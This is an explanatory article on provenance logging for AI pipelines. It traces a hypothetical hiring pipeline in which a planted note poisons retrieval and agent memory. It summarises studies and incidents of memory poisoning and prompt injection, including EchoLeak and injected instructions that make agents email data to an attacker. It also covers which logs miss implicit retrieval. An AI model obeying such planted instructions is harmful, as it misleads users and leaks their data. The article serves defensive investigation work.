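# Provenance Logging for AI Pipelines: Recording What Each Component Read So That Poisoning Can Be Reconstructed

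## How poisoned text travels through an AI pipeline, and what an investigator needs to know

Provenance logging means recording where each item of data in a software system came from, what changed it and what used it. In systems built around language models, most of that data is text, such as documents, search results, notes the software saved for itself and the output of other programs. A planted passage can pass through several of these forms and alter a decision weeks later. The people who then have to explain the decision, such as security staff, auditors and on-call engineers, need a record made at the time. Demand for such records is growing. The companion report to the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, lists auditability and traceable identity among ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). The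 EU's AI Act also requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk.

A pipeline is a set of linked components that together produce an output or take an action. The central component is usually a language model, which takes in text and returns text. A retriever searches a store of documents for the model. Tools are functions the model can call, such as a web search or a calendar. Many pipelines run the model as an agent, meaning in a loop where its output determines the next step. They also give it a memory, where it saves text in one session and can read it in a later one. Larger pipelines add sub-agents, which are additional models that handle part of a job and return a result.

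The context of a model call is everything the model receives for that call, as finally assembled. It typically holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, passages from the retriever, saved memories and the results of earlier tool calls, joined into one sequence of text. The model carries nothing over from the previous call unless the surrounding software puts it back into the context. So any outside text that shaped an output must have passed through the context of that call or an earlier one, which is what makes reconstruction possible. Instructions and reference material reach the model through the same channel, so a sentence inside a retrieved document can work as a command. Someone who poisons a source exploits this by planting text or data in it so that a component that reads it later misbehaves.

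### One note in a hiring pipeline

A hypothetical employer screens job applicants with such a pipeline. The pipeline handles 20,000 screenings a month, each with 12 model calls for steps such as reading the CV, checking each requirement and drafting a summary. For every call, the retriever fetches 8 passages of 400 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one) from a shared knowledge base of job descriptions, hiring guidance and recruiters' notes. That comes to 240,000 calls and 1.92 million retrieved passages a month.

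On 3 March someone uses a contractor's account to upload a two-page note on logistics qualifications. Most of it is accurate, but one paragraph states that a certificate from a particular training company counts as five years' experience, a rule that nobody at the employer ever set. Indexing software splits the note into passages, called chunks, and stores them so that the retriever can fetch each one separately. The chunk with the false paragraph doesn't include the note's title or the uploader's name unless the software copied them into it.

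Two days later the pipeline screens an applicant for a warehouse supervisor's job. The retriever picks the eight chunks that best match the query, including the false paragraph, and the software places them in the context before the model answers. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model's summary of the applicant reads "experience requirement met". At the end of the session the agent saves a memory that the certificate can replace experience for logistics roles.

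On 20 March an editor spots the odd paragraph and deletes it, and everyone assumes the matter is closed. On 2 April the pipeline screens applicants for a different logistics role. The retriever returns eight clean chunks, the software loads the saved memory, and the model ranks a certificate holder above someone with six years in the job. The recruiter sees six names with scores. When a rejected applicant complains on 18 April, the false paragraph is gone from the knowledge base and no phrase from the note appears in the shortlist.

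*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five real memory systems would retain a malicious instruction. The researchers appended the instruction to one tool result, let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks over many sessions, and then searched each system for it. They sorted the stored copies into exact, transformed (the meaning survives in new words) and fragmented (only part of the meaning survives). With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna as the model and an untuned instruction, four systems kept some version in at least 97% of runs. The fifth, Mem0, which uses a language model to extract facts from each session, kept one in 61%.

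The text a system stores can differ a good deal from what it later gives the model. A-MEM retrieved the poisoned text in 90% of later sessions and Graphiti in 33%. In one banking run, Graphiti stored the instruction word for word, but the facts it returned to the agent left it out. In Memora, the search matched a harmless fact, and the software then followed a link from that fact to the poisoned session record and added the record to the context. Anyone who inspected only the primary search results would have missed the poisoned record.

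Poison can also spread from one memory entry to another. When an agent acts on a planted instruction and the software saves an account of the session to memory, the new entry can carry the instruction too. Yang and colleagues found at least one such copy in the context in 18% to 40% of the sessions where poison came back, depending on the system. After they tuned the instruction to each system, the range was 37% to 63%. Deleting the original entry would have left those copies in place.

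An agent that retrieves a planted instruction does not always act on it. With the untuned instruction, the agent did what the attacker wanted in roughly a quarter of the sessions that retrieved it, and in 14% for Mem0. How long the danger lasts depends on more than the choice of memory system. Letta still acted on the tuned instruction in about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions after the planting. But when the researchers first filled its memory with about 50 harmless conversations, it did not act on the instruction in any session after the planting session.

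Whether a poisoned memory resurfaces also depends on the later task. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, planted false memories about a user through a document, removed the document, and tested new conversations. In their tests of conversational behaviour, the component that selects memories retrieved the planted one for 90% to 95% of related questions and 3% to 8% of unrelated ones. A spot check with random questions would therefore tend to miss it. The researchers also tried the planting step on the public web versions of ChatGPT and Claude, where each assistant saved the target memory in 24 of 25 attempts. This shows that live products are exposed, but it gives little indication of how often an arbitrary attempt would succeed, because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked in the laboratory.

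### Poisoned sources and poisoned training data

The word "poisoning" also covers attacks on the data that developers use to train a model. Training turns text into changes in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A poisoned training document therefore affects every user of that model, at no particular moment that a log could capture, and taking the document down afterwards does not reverse the changes. The provenance logging described here covers only text that arrives through retrieval or memory. That text does not change the weights, and it enters a particular context at a particular time, which a pipeline can record.

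Public discussion often confuses poisoned training data with poisoned pages that an assistant retrieves when it answers. In early 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page that falsely presented him as a champion hot-dog eater among technology reporters. According to his article *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, ChatGPT and Google then repeated the claim to anyone who asked. The assistants most likely found the page by searching the web when somebody asked, because they repeated the claim so soon after he published it, although Schneier (2026) discussed the episode under the title *Poisoning AI Training Data*. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, an interview recorded after the experiment, Germain said the tip that prompted it came "a couple of weeks ago", so the delay was no longer than that. A reader's comment under Schneier's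 post quotes the chatbot Grok as putting the delay at about 24 hours, though Grok is an unreliable source.

This case is unusually easy to investigate because the investigator planted the item and knew its exact wording and date. Even so, an outsider can only question the assistants and read their replies. Only the two companies' own records could show how many other people received the false answer and whether any system saved it.

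### What Microsoft could and could not establish

The best-documented real-world case of planted memories comes from Microsoft (2026), whose security researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, designed to write advertising into the memory of people's AI assistants. The companies usually put the prompt in a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page. Clicking the button opens the reader's assistant with a request already filled in, to summarize the page and remember the site as a trusted source. The companies were ordinary businesses, including a security vendor. The researchers traced the practice to ready-made tools, including CiteMET, a software package sold as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

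So Microsoft had the exact wording, the senders and the tooling, and customers who use its link-protection feature can look up who clicked. But this evidence does not show whether the assistant saved anything or which later answers changed. Microsoft's guidance therefore says only that such links indicate that users "may have clicked" and "could have compromised AI memories". Its story of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong cloud supplier is hypothetical. Users can open their settings and read what the assistant has saved, but they can't tell from this how it got there or what effect it has had since.

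Retrying the links does not reliably show what they did earlier. Microsoft reports that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour because protections had changed, so a link that fails in February may still have worked in December.

### Four questions, and the ordinary log

An investigator who wants to close a case like the invented employer's has to answer four questions.

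1. Which item caused the outcome?
2. How and when did that item enter the pipeline?
3. Which outputs and actions did it influence?
4. What still carries its effect?

Suppose the employer kept what ordinary business software keeps, namely the time, the user, the status and the final output. The entry for the disputed shortlist looks like this:

```
2026-04-02 09:14:07  user=recruiter-17  job=shortlist-8812  status=OK  output="6 candidates ranked: D 87, A 81, F 78, ..."
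```

The cause was a saved memory, which came from one chunk of one note. A single screening draws on 96 retrieved passages across its 12 calls, as well as the CV and the memories, and the entry names none of them. Printing the pipeline's sources under each answer would not be enough either. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agents' runs can be recorded and checked, distinguishes the evidence that supports a conclusion from the material that influenced it. A false memory can cause an action without supporting any conclusion. To trace influence, the investigator needs to know at least what each component read.

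The log is misleading about how the poisoned text entered the pipeline. Its timestamp is that of the shortlist, 30 days after the upload, and the user it names is a recruiter who did nothing wrong. Poisoned text can also enter without an upload. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes a flaw called EchoLeak, which security researchers at Aim Labs reported to Microsoft in January 2025 and which Microsoft finished patching that May. An attacker could send an employee an ordinary email, and Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, could later retrieve it and leak company data without the employee clicking on anything. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. People outside Microsoft cannot check that claim, and an employer could make the same claim about its own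 pipeline only if it had a record of what the assistant had retrieved.

The employer also has to find the other affected applicants. The pipeline ran about 29,000 screenings between the first retrieval on 5 March and the complaint on 18 April. Some received the chunk, some received the memory, and most received neither. Even where the poison arrived, it may have changed nothing. All 29,000 screenings look alike in the log, each with a status of OK. Searching the outputs for the note's wording finds nothing because the wording never reached an output. The employer therefore has to either screen everyone again or guess which applicants were affected.

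The knowledge base has looked clean since 20 March, but the memory is still in use. Later memories written under its influence and the summaries in applicants' files may be too. An ordinary log has no entries for such writes. Yang and colleagues could separate the original memories from those derived from them because they knew the planted text and compared snapshots of the memory store from before and after the planting. The employer doesn't know the planted text and has no such snapshots.

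Fortuna's *When the AI lies to its own logs* describes the same gap in incident response. Investigators may still have the gateway, identity and network logs, but the prompt context, the retrieved text and the state of the software that links the components were never kept. Where a system does keep such data, much of it expires within 7 to 30 days. The applicant complains 44 days after the retrieval that started the incident, when much of that data would have expired.

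## What to record each time a component reads something

The employer's log has only one line per job. To follow the false paragraph from the note to the shortlist, an investigator needs an entry for each operation within the job, such as a search, model call, tool call or memory write. Engineers already collect such entries to find slow or broken steps. They call the record of one operation a span and the record of a whole run a trace. Each span includes its own ID, the ID of its trace, the ID of the span that started it, its start and end times, and the component's name and version.

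A screening with 12 model calls, 12 retrievals, one memory read and one memory write produces 26 spans. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a study of fault-finding in agent systems, reports tens to a few hundred spans for a typical run, so 26 is an ordinary number.

Engineers who only want to find slow steps can stop there. An investigator also needs to know what each component read. Every extra field should help answer at least one of the four questions: cause, entry, reach (what the item influenced) or residue (what still carries its effect).

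### Retrievers

For each search, the retriever's span should contain these fields:

- **Query text.** In an agent, a model often writes the query, so the recruiter's request doesn't show what the retriever searched for. The query helps explain why the false paragraph came up at all (cause).
- **Filters**, such as a limit to one department's documents or to files the user may open. They show whether a contractor's note should have been eligible (entry).
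- **Index version.** The index is the searchable copy of the chunks. The editor deleted the note on 20 March, so anyone who repeats the 5 March search in April gets different results. The version identifies the state of the index that the retriever actually searched (cause).
- **Chunk and document identifiers.** With these, the employer can search its log for one chunk and list every screening that retrieved it, instead of guessing among 29,000 (reach).
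- **A content hash of each chunk**, which is a short fingerprint computed from the chunk's bytes. If someone edits a chunk and the software keeps the old identifier, the hash still changes. It separates the screenings that received the false paragraph from those that received a corrected one (cause and reach).
- **Rank and score.** The score measures how well a chunk matched the query. A chunk that comes first for many unrelated jobs deserves more suspicion than one that came eighth once (cause).

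Some retrievers also return items that did not match the query, as Memora did in the tests by Yang and colleagues. The span should therefore record whether each item was returned because it matched the query or because another item linked to it.

### Model calls

Software between the retriever and the model often changes the retrieved text. It may remove duplicates, drop chunks to stay under the model's length limit, or replace the older part of a conversation with a summary. A retrieval span can therefore list eight chunks when the model received only five.

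Each model call needs its own list of the context as finally assembled. The list should give each item in order, with its identifier and hash, and state whether it was included whole, truncated or summarized. It should also name what the software left out, because a chunk that never reached the model can be ruled out as a direct influence on that call.

A summary counts as a new item, with its own identifier and a list of the items it condenses. Without that list, investigators can't trace a false claim back past the summary, because the summary may repeat the claim in different words from the source.

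The context also includes descriptions of the available tools, and an attacker who can edit a description can influence every call that includes it. These descriptions are long, so OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of standard field names for AI logs, advises against recording their optional parts by default. Since they rarely change, the employer could store each version once and put only its identifier and hash in the span.

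The span should record both the model name requested and the version served, because a customer can request a model by a general name and receive a particular dated release. If the provider switched versions on 1 April, the employer would need to rule out the switch as the cause of the odd ranking on 2 April.

To run a call again, an investigator needs its sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks its words. The main setting is temperature. Some services also accept a seed, a number that makes random choices more repeatable, though OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* describes a repeated seed only as making the same result "more likely". A faithful replay also requires other fields.

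Finally, the output needs an identifier and a hash, since another component will probably read it as input (reach).

### Writes to memory and to the index

*MemLineage* (2026), which proposes a defence for agent memory, describes the usual memory entry as a text, a creation time and whatever else the software attaches. Either the surrounding software writes the entry at a user's request or the agent decides to write it. From the text and time alone, the employer would learn that a memory about certificates appeared on 5 March, but not who or what put it there.

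A write record should therefore contain the operation (create, update or delete), the entry's identifier and version, its content or hash, the time, the session, the writer and the parent items. The writer field needs to name both the account that started the session and the component that decided to save the entry. On 5 March a recruiter started the session and the agent chose to save the memory, so a record with only the account would have attributed the write to the recruiter, as the ordinary log did.

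Parent items are the items a new entry came from. They let the employer trace the deleted note to the memory that remained after it (residue). They are harder to record than the other fields because the agent read up to 96 different retrieved passages during the screening, and the software can't detect which of them the model relied on when it composed the memory. The software can record everything in the context of the call that composed the memory. The agent could also name its source, but that is a self-report and should go in a separate field. The full list will include many items that didn't influence the memory, so a clean-up based on it will check more memories than necessary, which is better for an investigator than missing the poisoned one.

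The same applies to the knowledge base. According to RAND's *Data Provenance*, a page in a security guide, tracking typically begins at ingestion, when software first collects the data. For the note, that means recording the uploading account, the time, a hash of the original file, the version of the splitting software and the identifiers of the resulting chunks. With these fields, an investigator can trace the false paragraph to its entry on 3 March through the contractor's account, but can't tell who was using the account.

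Pipelines also need to record updates and deletions, and to keep the old text. Latitude's *Memory*, the documentation of a commercial monitoring product, describes one way to do this. Each write stores the record's full text after the change, so the product can display every earlier version and the exact differences between any two. Customers have to send the whole text each time, because Latitude treats anything missing as deleted. The product also lists each read of a memory with the query that matched it, which would show the employer every session that loaded the false memory (reach).

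### Tools and sub-agents

The record of a tool call needs to include the tool's name and version, the arguments, the result, the status and a call identifier. Poisoned text can enter through the result, for example when the tool fetches a web page. The arguments of later calls show how far the poisoning reached, such as whether the agent tried to send a rejection email.

The tool described in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) records which agent acted, that agent's step number and the tool-call identifier, with an optional short preview and hash of the arguments. Keeping only hashes saves space, but a hash can only confirm that a call used a text the investigator already has, so a copy of the result has to be kept somewhere.

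When one component calls another, their records must be linked. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five agents that helps staff monitor computer systems. Each agent writes its own log, so anyone who wants to follow a request across agents has to join the logs. The paper proposes passing trace context between the agents. This is a small set of identifiers that the caller attaches to its message and the receiver copies into its own spans.

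Matching by time would be a poor substitute. If the hypothetical employer ran all 20,000 of its monthly screenings during office hours, about two would start every minute, and their steps would overlap.

The link should also record whose authority a sub-agent acted under. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for multi-agent systems, cites work showing that different ways of delegating authority can leave identical logs. If a sub-agent deletes an applicant's file, the span should record which agent assigned the task and what permission that agent passed on.

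Even a complete span shows only what the software reports about its own actions. *ExecWeave* (2026) points out that a tool that hasn't been set up to report its actions leaves no span, and that a span may record a declared action that never took effect. It therefore pairs spans with observations from the operating system, which can confirm, for example, that a program wrote a file.

### Joining the records into a graph

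These records refer to one another by identifier, so an investigator can draw them as a graph. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a general vocabulary for such graphs in 2013 under the name PROV. It has three basic types:

- An entity is a thing, such as a note, a chunk, a memory or a shortlist.
- An activity is something that happens over a period of time, such as a search or a model call.
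- An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software that bears responsibility. This is broader than an AI agent, since the contractor's account can stand for an agent in PROV's sense.

Labelled arrows connect entities, activities and agents, and each arrow points from the later thing to the earlier one. An activity `used` an entity, and an entity `wasGeneratedBy` an activity. One entity `wasDerivedFrom` another when it results from transforming the other, as when indexing software cuts a chunk from a note. An entity `wasAttributedTo` the agent responsible for it.

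The invented incident looks like this in PROV's terms:

```
shortlist-8812
  | wasGeneratedBy
  v
call-0402 (ranking, 2 April) --used--> 8 clean chunks, 6 summaries
  | used
  v
memory-311
  | wasGeneratedBy
  v
save-0305 (5 March)                summary-6021
  | used                             | wasGeneratedBy
  v                                  v
chunk-512-3 <--------used-------- call-0305 (5 March)
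  | wasDerivedFrom
  v
note-512 --wasAttributedTo--> contractor-04
```

The arrows lead down from the shortlist to the note and the account that uploaded it. Following them backward, up from the chunk, leads to the memory and the summary in the first applicant's file. The deletion on 20 March removed `note-512` and its chunks from the knowledge base but left everything above them unchanged.

Each activity in the drawing stands for a full span. The invented record for the ranking call, `call-0402`, might read as follows, with token counts in the fourth column:

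```
trace      run-8812
span       call-0402    parent: rank-candidates
time       2026-04-02 09:13:58 to 09:14:06
component  ranking-agent 2.8.1
model      requested: hire-model
           served:    hire-model-2026-03-15
sampling   temperature 0.2, no seed
context    5,700 tokens, sha256 5b0e...
   1     instructions  rank-prompt v14   620  whole  91c4...
   2     memory        memory-311 v1      40  whole  e07a...
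   3     chunk         chunk-118-2       400  whole  3d5f...
   4-10  (7 more chunks, 400 tokens each)
   11    summary       summary-A         300  of cv-A  77b2...
   12-16 (5 more summaries, 300 tokens each)
   17    request       request-8812       40  whole  0ac9...
left out   memory-207 (length limit)
output     shortlist-8812, sha256 c61b...
```

The ordinary log lacked the second line of the context. From that line, the investigator looks up the write record for `memory-311`, which leads to the session on 5 March and the chunks it retrieved. In the graph, every line of the context becomes a `used` arrow and the output becomes a `wasGeneratedBy` arrow, so software can build the graph from the spans.

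The ranking call `used` the memory and the eight clean chunks in the same sense, so the graph doesn't show which of them changed the ranking. Wang and colleagues define nine relations for agent graphs, partly to distinguish the items a step used from those it depended on. Software can log directly that a step used or generated an item, but dependence always has to be inferred, by rerunning the step without the item or doing a similar test. The least reliable arrows are those the agent itself reports, such as citations, because a model can cite a passage it did not use. A good graph therefore records how each arrow was established, so that investigators don't mistake the model's explanation for an observed fact.

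*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds types for prompts and model calls, which PROV lacks. In this extension, an AI agent is a kind of PROV agent, and each tool run and model call is an activity. A model call uses a prompt and a model, and the model's entry records its name, provider and settings such as temperature. The call generates a response, which the graph attributes to the AI agent. The agent's decision is a separate entity, so an investigator can follow what later steps did with it. PROV's `wasInformedBy` relation connects a tool run to the model calls that informed it.

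Souza and colleagues demonstrated this on a metal 3D-printing workflow at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. An AI agent chooses how to print each layer, and each decision informs the next, so a single error can spread through the whole print, as a false memory spreads through later screenings. The graph let users trace an output back to earlier prompts, inputs and decisions. The evaluation was preliminary, and the live link between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development. The demonstration showed that the vocabulary fits a real workflow, but did not test whether anyone could use it to reconstruct a poisoning.

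The accompanying software is easy to add. A developer marks each tool function with one line of code and puts a wrapper around the model, which then saves every prompt, response and model setting. The wrapper saves each prompt as one object, so to trace `chunk-512-3`, the employer would have to register each chunk inside the prompt as a separate entity. The first version also describes the AI agent only by name and identifier, which would not show that someone had changed the agent's code between March and April.

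### What the available formats leave out

An employer that wants standard tools will probably find OpenTelemetry first, an open-source project that defines common formats for traces. Its conventions for generative AI specify which fields a span should have for a model call, a retrieval or a tool call. They include most of the fields an investigator needs, but many are off by default.

In the April 2026 version of the specification, every retrieval span must contain the type of operation. Some other fields, such as the data source's identifier, are required only when they apply. The query and the list of retrieved documents are "opt-in", so the software records them only if a developer switches them on. With default settings, the employer's span for the 5 March search would show that a retrieval from the hiring knowledge base took place and how long it took, but it would not mention any of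 the eight chunks. Even with the list switched on, the specification requires only an identifier and a score for each document, with no hash or index version.

OpenTelemetry applies the same default to instructions, model inputs and model outputs because these texts are often large and sensitive, and people who are allowed to read operational data are not always allowed to read users' data. For production systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, it recommends storing the text separately and putting a reference in the span. This works well for an investigator as long as the text is still available after the incident. However, as of the April version, the project had not yet defined a common way to write these references, so each team that uses OpenTelemetry has to invent its own.

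The April specification has no memory operations, but *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Boyu Wang, 2026), a post on the blog of the software company TrueFoundry, lists them among the operations covered by August. Latitude documents their fields as the memory store, the record, the number of records, the search query and the content. Its list has no field for parent items that would connect `memory-311` to the poisoned chunk. Latitude's own software also omits the content and the query unless the customer turns them on.

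The conventions are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a blog post by a database company, reports that release 1.37 replaced one event per message with three combined fields, and that release 1.40 added the retrieval span. In June 2026 the project moved its AI conventions to a separate repository, which had no official release as of 21 August. An investigator who searches months of logs under the current field names can miss older entries, so each span should also record which version of the conventions it follows.

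JFrog, a company that sells tools for storing and releasing software, instead starts with the finished result and asks which agent sessions affected it (Kainan and Hershman, 2026, *Agentic process evidence*). Its format is mainly for AI-written code, where the result is a commit (a saved change to a program), but it also covers cases such as a resolved support ticket.

In this format, each session produces a log with an identifier, the name and version of the software running the agent, and a timeline of events such as prompts, tool calls and replies. When the work is done, the software creates a signed statement with the name and hash of the result and the location and hash of each session log. If someone later edits a log, it will no longer match its hash. The statement must also name an accountable owner, which none of the OpenTelemetry fields described here does. The signature shows who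 signed the statement, but not whether it is complete or true.

For the invented employer, the result would be `shortlist-8812`, and the statement would cite the session of 2 April. It would probably not cite the session of 5 March, where the poison entered memory. The format has a field for a parent session, but this is for a session that started another one, not an earlier session whose memory the agent loaded. The employer could list the memory and its hash as a "context artifact", an optional field for policies and other inputs, but would still need a write record to trace the memory to the earlier session. Kainan and Hershman describe a design and do not report on its use, so nobody yet knows how well people would fill in the optional fields.

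The table compares the two formats on the fields described above. "None" means the format has no named field, although both formats allow custom ones. The memory entries under OpenTelemetry are based on Latitude's documentation.

| Field | Question | OpenTelemetry | Agentic Process Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search query | Cause | Opt-in | None |
| Index version | Cause | None | None |
| Chunk identifiers and scores | Reach, cause | Opt-in | None |
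| Chunk hash | Cause, reach | None | Optional, as a context artifact |
| Assembled context | Cause | Opt-in | Prompt, as a timeline event |
| Items left out of the context | Cause | None | None |
| Model version served | Cause | Recommended | Optional |
| Temperature | Cause | Recommended | None |
| Memory content | Residue | Opt-in | None |
| Parents of a memory | Residue | None | None |
| Tool arguments and results | Reach, entry | Opt-in | Timeline events |
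| Link from caller to callee | Reach | Parent span | Optional parent session |
| Hash of the final result | Reach | None | Mandatory |

An employer could use both, with OpenTelemetry spans for the individual steps and a signed statement for each shortlist. It would still have to add its own fields for the index version, the items left out and the parents of each memory.

*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a graph for security investigations called Agent-BOM, after the software bill of materials, an inventory of a program's components. One layer holds lasting items such as models, tools, knowledge sources and stored memories. The other holds what happens during a run, including goals, context, reasoning, decisions and actions. Links between the layers show, for example, which stored memory entered which context. Nodes and links also carry security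 details such as an item's source and whether anyone authorised an action.

An investigator using this graph starts at a suspicious point, traces backward to its source, then forward to its effects, and finally checks the security details along the path against a rule. Li and colleagues wrote such rules for a list of ten major risks to AI agents from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security. The employer can use these rules to test its log. If it can't run the rule for memory poisoning because a link is missing, it knows which field to add.

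The researchers built the graph from live runs of an agent platform called OpenClaw and staged four combined attacks, one of which planted a memory in one session and exploited it in another. They report that the graph reconstructed the attack chains. They also rated ten kinds of record on six audit questions, and gave only their own full marks on all six. The staged attacks are better evidence than this comparison, which deserves little weight because the researchers chose the questions and did the scoring.

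The reasoning and decision nodes are the graph's most distinctive but also its least certain, because they depend on the model's own explanations. Wang and colleagues classify links based on such text as self-reports. The employer could keep these nodes as leads and rely on the recorded context to establish what the model had received.

### No agreed way to score a log

An employer choosing among these formats has no published score that shows which one gives investigators the most complete trail. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works, including 26 benchmarks and datasets, and none of the 26 evaluates the complete chain of provenance. For example, a benchmark built to check citations rarely includes correct answers about which memory affected which tool call.

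The survey collected works by following citations from 15 starting papers, so it may have missed a suitable test. No independent second rater checked its benchmark ratings. The survey also warns against giving a log a single accuracy figure, because that figure would mix links that software recorded directly with links that someone inferred later. A log could get every `used` arrow right and still support wrong conclusions about what caused an outcome.

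Until better tests exist, the employer can run its own test on a copy of the pipeline. One employee plants a harmless marked note, lets the agent save a memory from it, deletes the note and runs more screenings. A colleague who doesn't know the note's wording then gets one affected output and the log, and tries to find the note, the memory and the other affected screenings. If the colleague gets stuck, the point where that happens shows which field the log is missing.

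## Where to place the recorder so that retrieved text is seen

To fill in a record like the one for `call-0402`, the employer needs software that copies the chunks and the memory as they enter the context. That software can sit in five places: the agent's log of its own tool calls, the framework that runs the agent, a proxy in front of the model or tools, the store of documents or memories, and the operating system. Each would capture a different part of the hiring incident. The tool-call log is the easiest to set up, but it would record neither the retrieval of the false paragraph nor the loading of the memory.

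### The agent's own log of tool calls

To use a tool, a model returns a request with the tool's name and arguments. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the context. Logging these requests and results takes little extra work, since the software handles them anyway. The log covers explicit retrieval, where the agent calls a search or memory tool, but misses implicit retrieval, where the software fetches text and inserts it without a tool call.

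In the invented pipeline, the retriever supplies eight chunks for every model call, whether or not the model asks for them. On 2 April the software also loads `memory-311` without a request from the model. Both are implicit retrievals. The only relevant tool call is on 5 March, when the agent saves the memory. An investigator with only the tool-call log would find that save, but not the chunk that led to it or the later session that loaded the memory.

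A study of AI agents with memory, published in June 2026 and revised since, measured this blind spot. In its experiments, a planted instruction told an agent to send material to an outside address, and the researcher checked whether a logged retrieval always came before the harmful action.

With explicit retrieval, it did in all 289 successful attacks that qualified for the analysis. These attacks covered 87 scenarios, four models, two ways of searching memory and two ways of sending the material out. This result was nearly guaranteed, because the agent could learn the address only by calling the tool.

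The count gives a weaker guarantee than its size suggests. Many of the 289 runs repeated a scenario under nearly identical conditions, so the researcher based the error margins on the number of distinct scenarios. If *n* independent scenarios produce no exception, the upper end of the 95% interval for the true exception rate is

```
z² / (n + z²),   with z = 1.96
```

The researcher had decided in advance that the upper limit should be at most 10%, which requires 35 scenarios. The largest of the eight groups of runs had 33 scenarios, which gave an upper limit of 10.4%, and the smallest had 7, which gave 35%. Combining two groups afterwards lowered the limit to 9.9%, but the researcher didn't count this as a pass because the plan had set the threshold for each group separately.

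A second experiment compared explicit and implicit retrieval using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The poison was a record of a past task that included the attacker's address, and the agent copied the example. When the agent had to search for past tasks with a tool, the address appeared in a tool result before the harmful action in all 80 successful attacks. When the software inserted similar past tasks itself, the address did not appear in a tool result before the harmful action in any of the 141 successful attacks. Another 288 runs without poison produced no outside emails, so the poison was responsible for the attacks. GPT-4o showed the same pattern, with 44 of 44 for explicit retrieval and 0 of 18 for implicit retrieval.

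That count is zero partly because the software inserts text without a tool call. The agent could still have saved the address to memory and looked it up again, which would have left a call in the log, but it never did so in the 141 attacks.

The researcher treats this comparison as directional evidence only. The implicit group's successes came from nine distinct scenarios, one fewer than the minimum set in advance, which puts the upper limit at about 30%. Contrary to the study's plan, only the explicit group's prompts included a hint to use the search tool. The hint may have helped produce the 80 out of 80, but it can't explain the zero. No other laboratory has yet reproduced the result.

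Earlier versions of the study claimed that agents stop consulting memory once an instruction is in their context. The researcher withdrew this claim after a follow-up with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the instruction in both the context and the memory store, the agent retrieved it from memory in 108 of 108 sessions. With the instruction in the context alone, it retrieved the planted entry in 0 of 108, because the store had no such entry. GPT-4.1 produced the same counts, although it often made several calls at once, so their order is uncertain in up to 140 of its 324 sessions. All the prompts told the agent to check its memory, so the experiment is weak evidence of what agents do unprompted. It does show that the missing retrievals in the earlier tests did not indicate that the agent had declined to look. The payload had arrived by a route that the tool-call log did not cover, so the log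 would have missed it with any model.

The follow-up also shows why the log should include what each call returned. The agent tried to look up a stored value in 15 of the 108 Gemini sessions where only the context contained the instruction. In ten of these, it got back only unrelated facts, and in four it asked for entries that didn't exist. In the last, it read back the attacker's address, which it had just saved. In a log of only tool names and times, all 15 would look like retrievals of the planted instruction.

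Memory writes can provide a second trace. In 24 of the 28 successful attacks with no preceding lookup, the agent had first saved something to memory. The original logs didn't include what it saved, so the researcher repeated the experiment with fuller logging and found the attacker's instruction in all 37 relevant saves. But in 53 attacks where the software handled retrieval and the agent had no memory tools, the log contained neither a lookup nor a save.

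### Why the same pattern fails as an alarm

The study also tested an alert that fires whenever an agent retrieves a memory and then sends something out. Harmless work often triggered it, with false-positive rates ranging from 24.7% to 57.6% across 13 models and 4,160 runs.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs are attacks and the alarm catches 98 of them. Even at the lowest false-positive rate, it flags about 2,445 of the 9,900 harmless runs, so fewer than 4% of its alerts are for real attacks. The researcher had earlier recommended the pattern as a first filter, followed by a check on the recipient's address, but withdrew that advice. The address check flagged all 129 legitimate external emails in the test.

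The problem would be even worse in the hiring pipeline, where the alarm would go off 20,000 times a month because every screening retrieves text before it produces a result.

An investigator starts with an output known to be wrong, so false alarms matter much less. A complete retrieval record narrows the search from the whole knowledge base to the chunks and memories that one screening received. A missing retrieval suggests that the text arrived another way, such as through the user's prompt or an unlogged component.

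The order of events can't show which retrieval mattered. The researcher also withdrew an earlier claim that a lookup before the harmful action implied memory poisoning. In a small test where the malicious instruction was in the user's prompt, the agent still looked something up first in 7 of 20 runs. The raw logs of that test are missing from the published data, and the researcher withdrew a larger evaluation of 965 sessions because no released file contained its results. The retrieval counts from the main experiments don't depend on either test.

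### Hooks in the framework

A framework is the software library that assembles contexts, calls the model and runs tools. Many frameworks let developers attach a hook, a function that runs at a fixed point such as the end of a search. A hook on the retriever can write a span for every search, including implicit retrieval, which the model never requested and which a log of the agent's calls would not record.

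In 80 runs from the same study, the agent had no working search tool, and the surrounding software inserted the search results. The test software kept its own log of whether the poisoned record was among them, with its rank and similarity score. It showed that the poisoned record reached the context in all 80 runs, 53 of which ended in a successful attack. The agent's tool-call log contained none of these retrievals.

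One hook is rarely enough. Under the study's condition for full coverage, every path from the stored poison to the harmful action must pass through at least one recorded retrieval. In the hiring example, the false paragraph can enter a context in at least three ways: as a chunk, through the saved memory, or through the summary in an applicant's file. A hook on the document retriever covers only the first, so the employer would also need hooks on the functions that load memories and applicant files.

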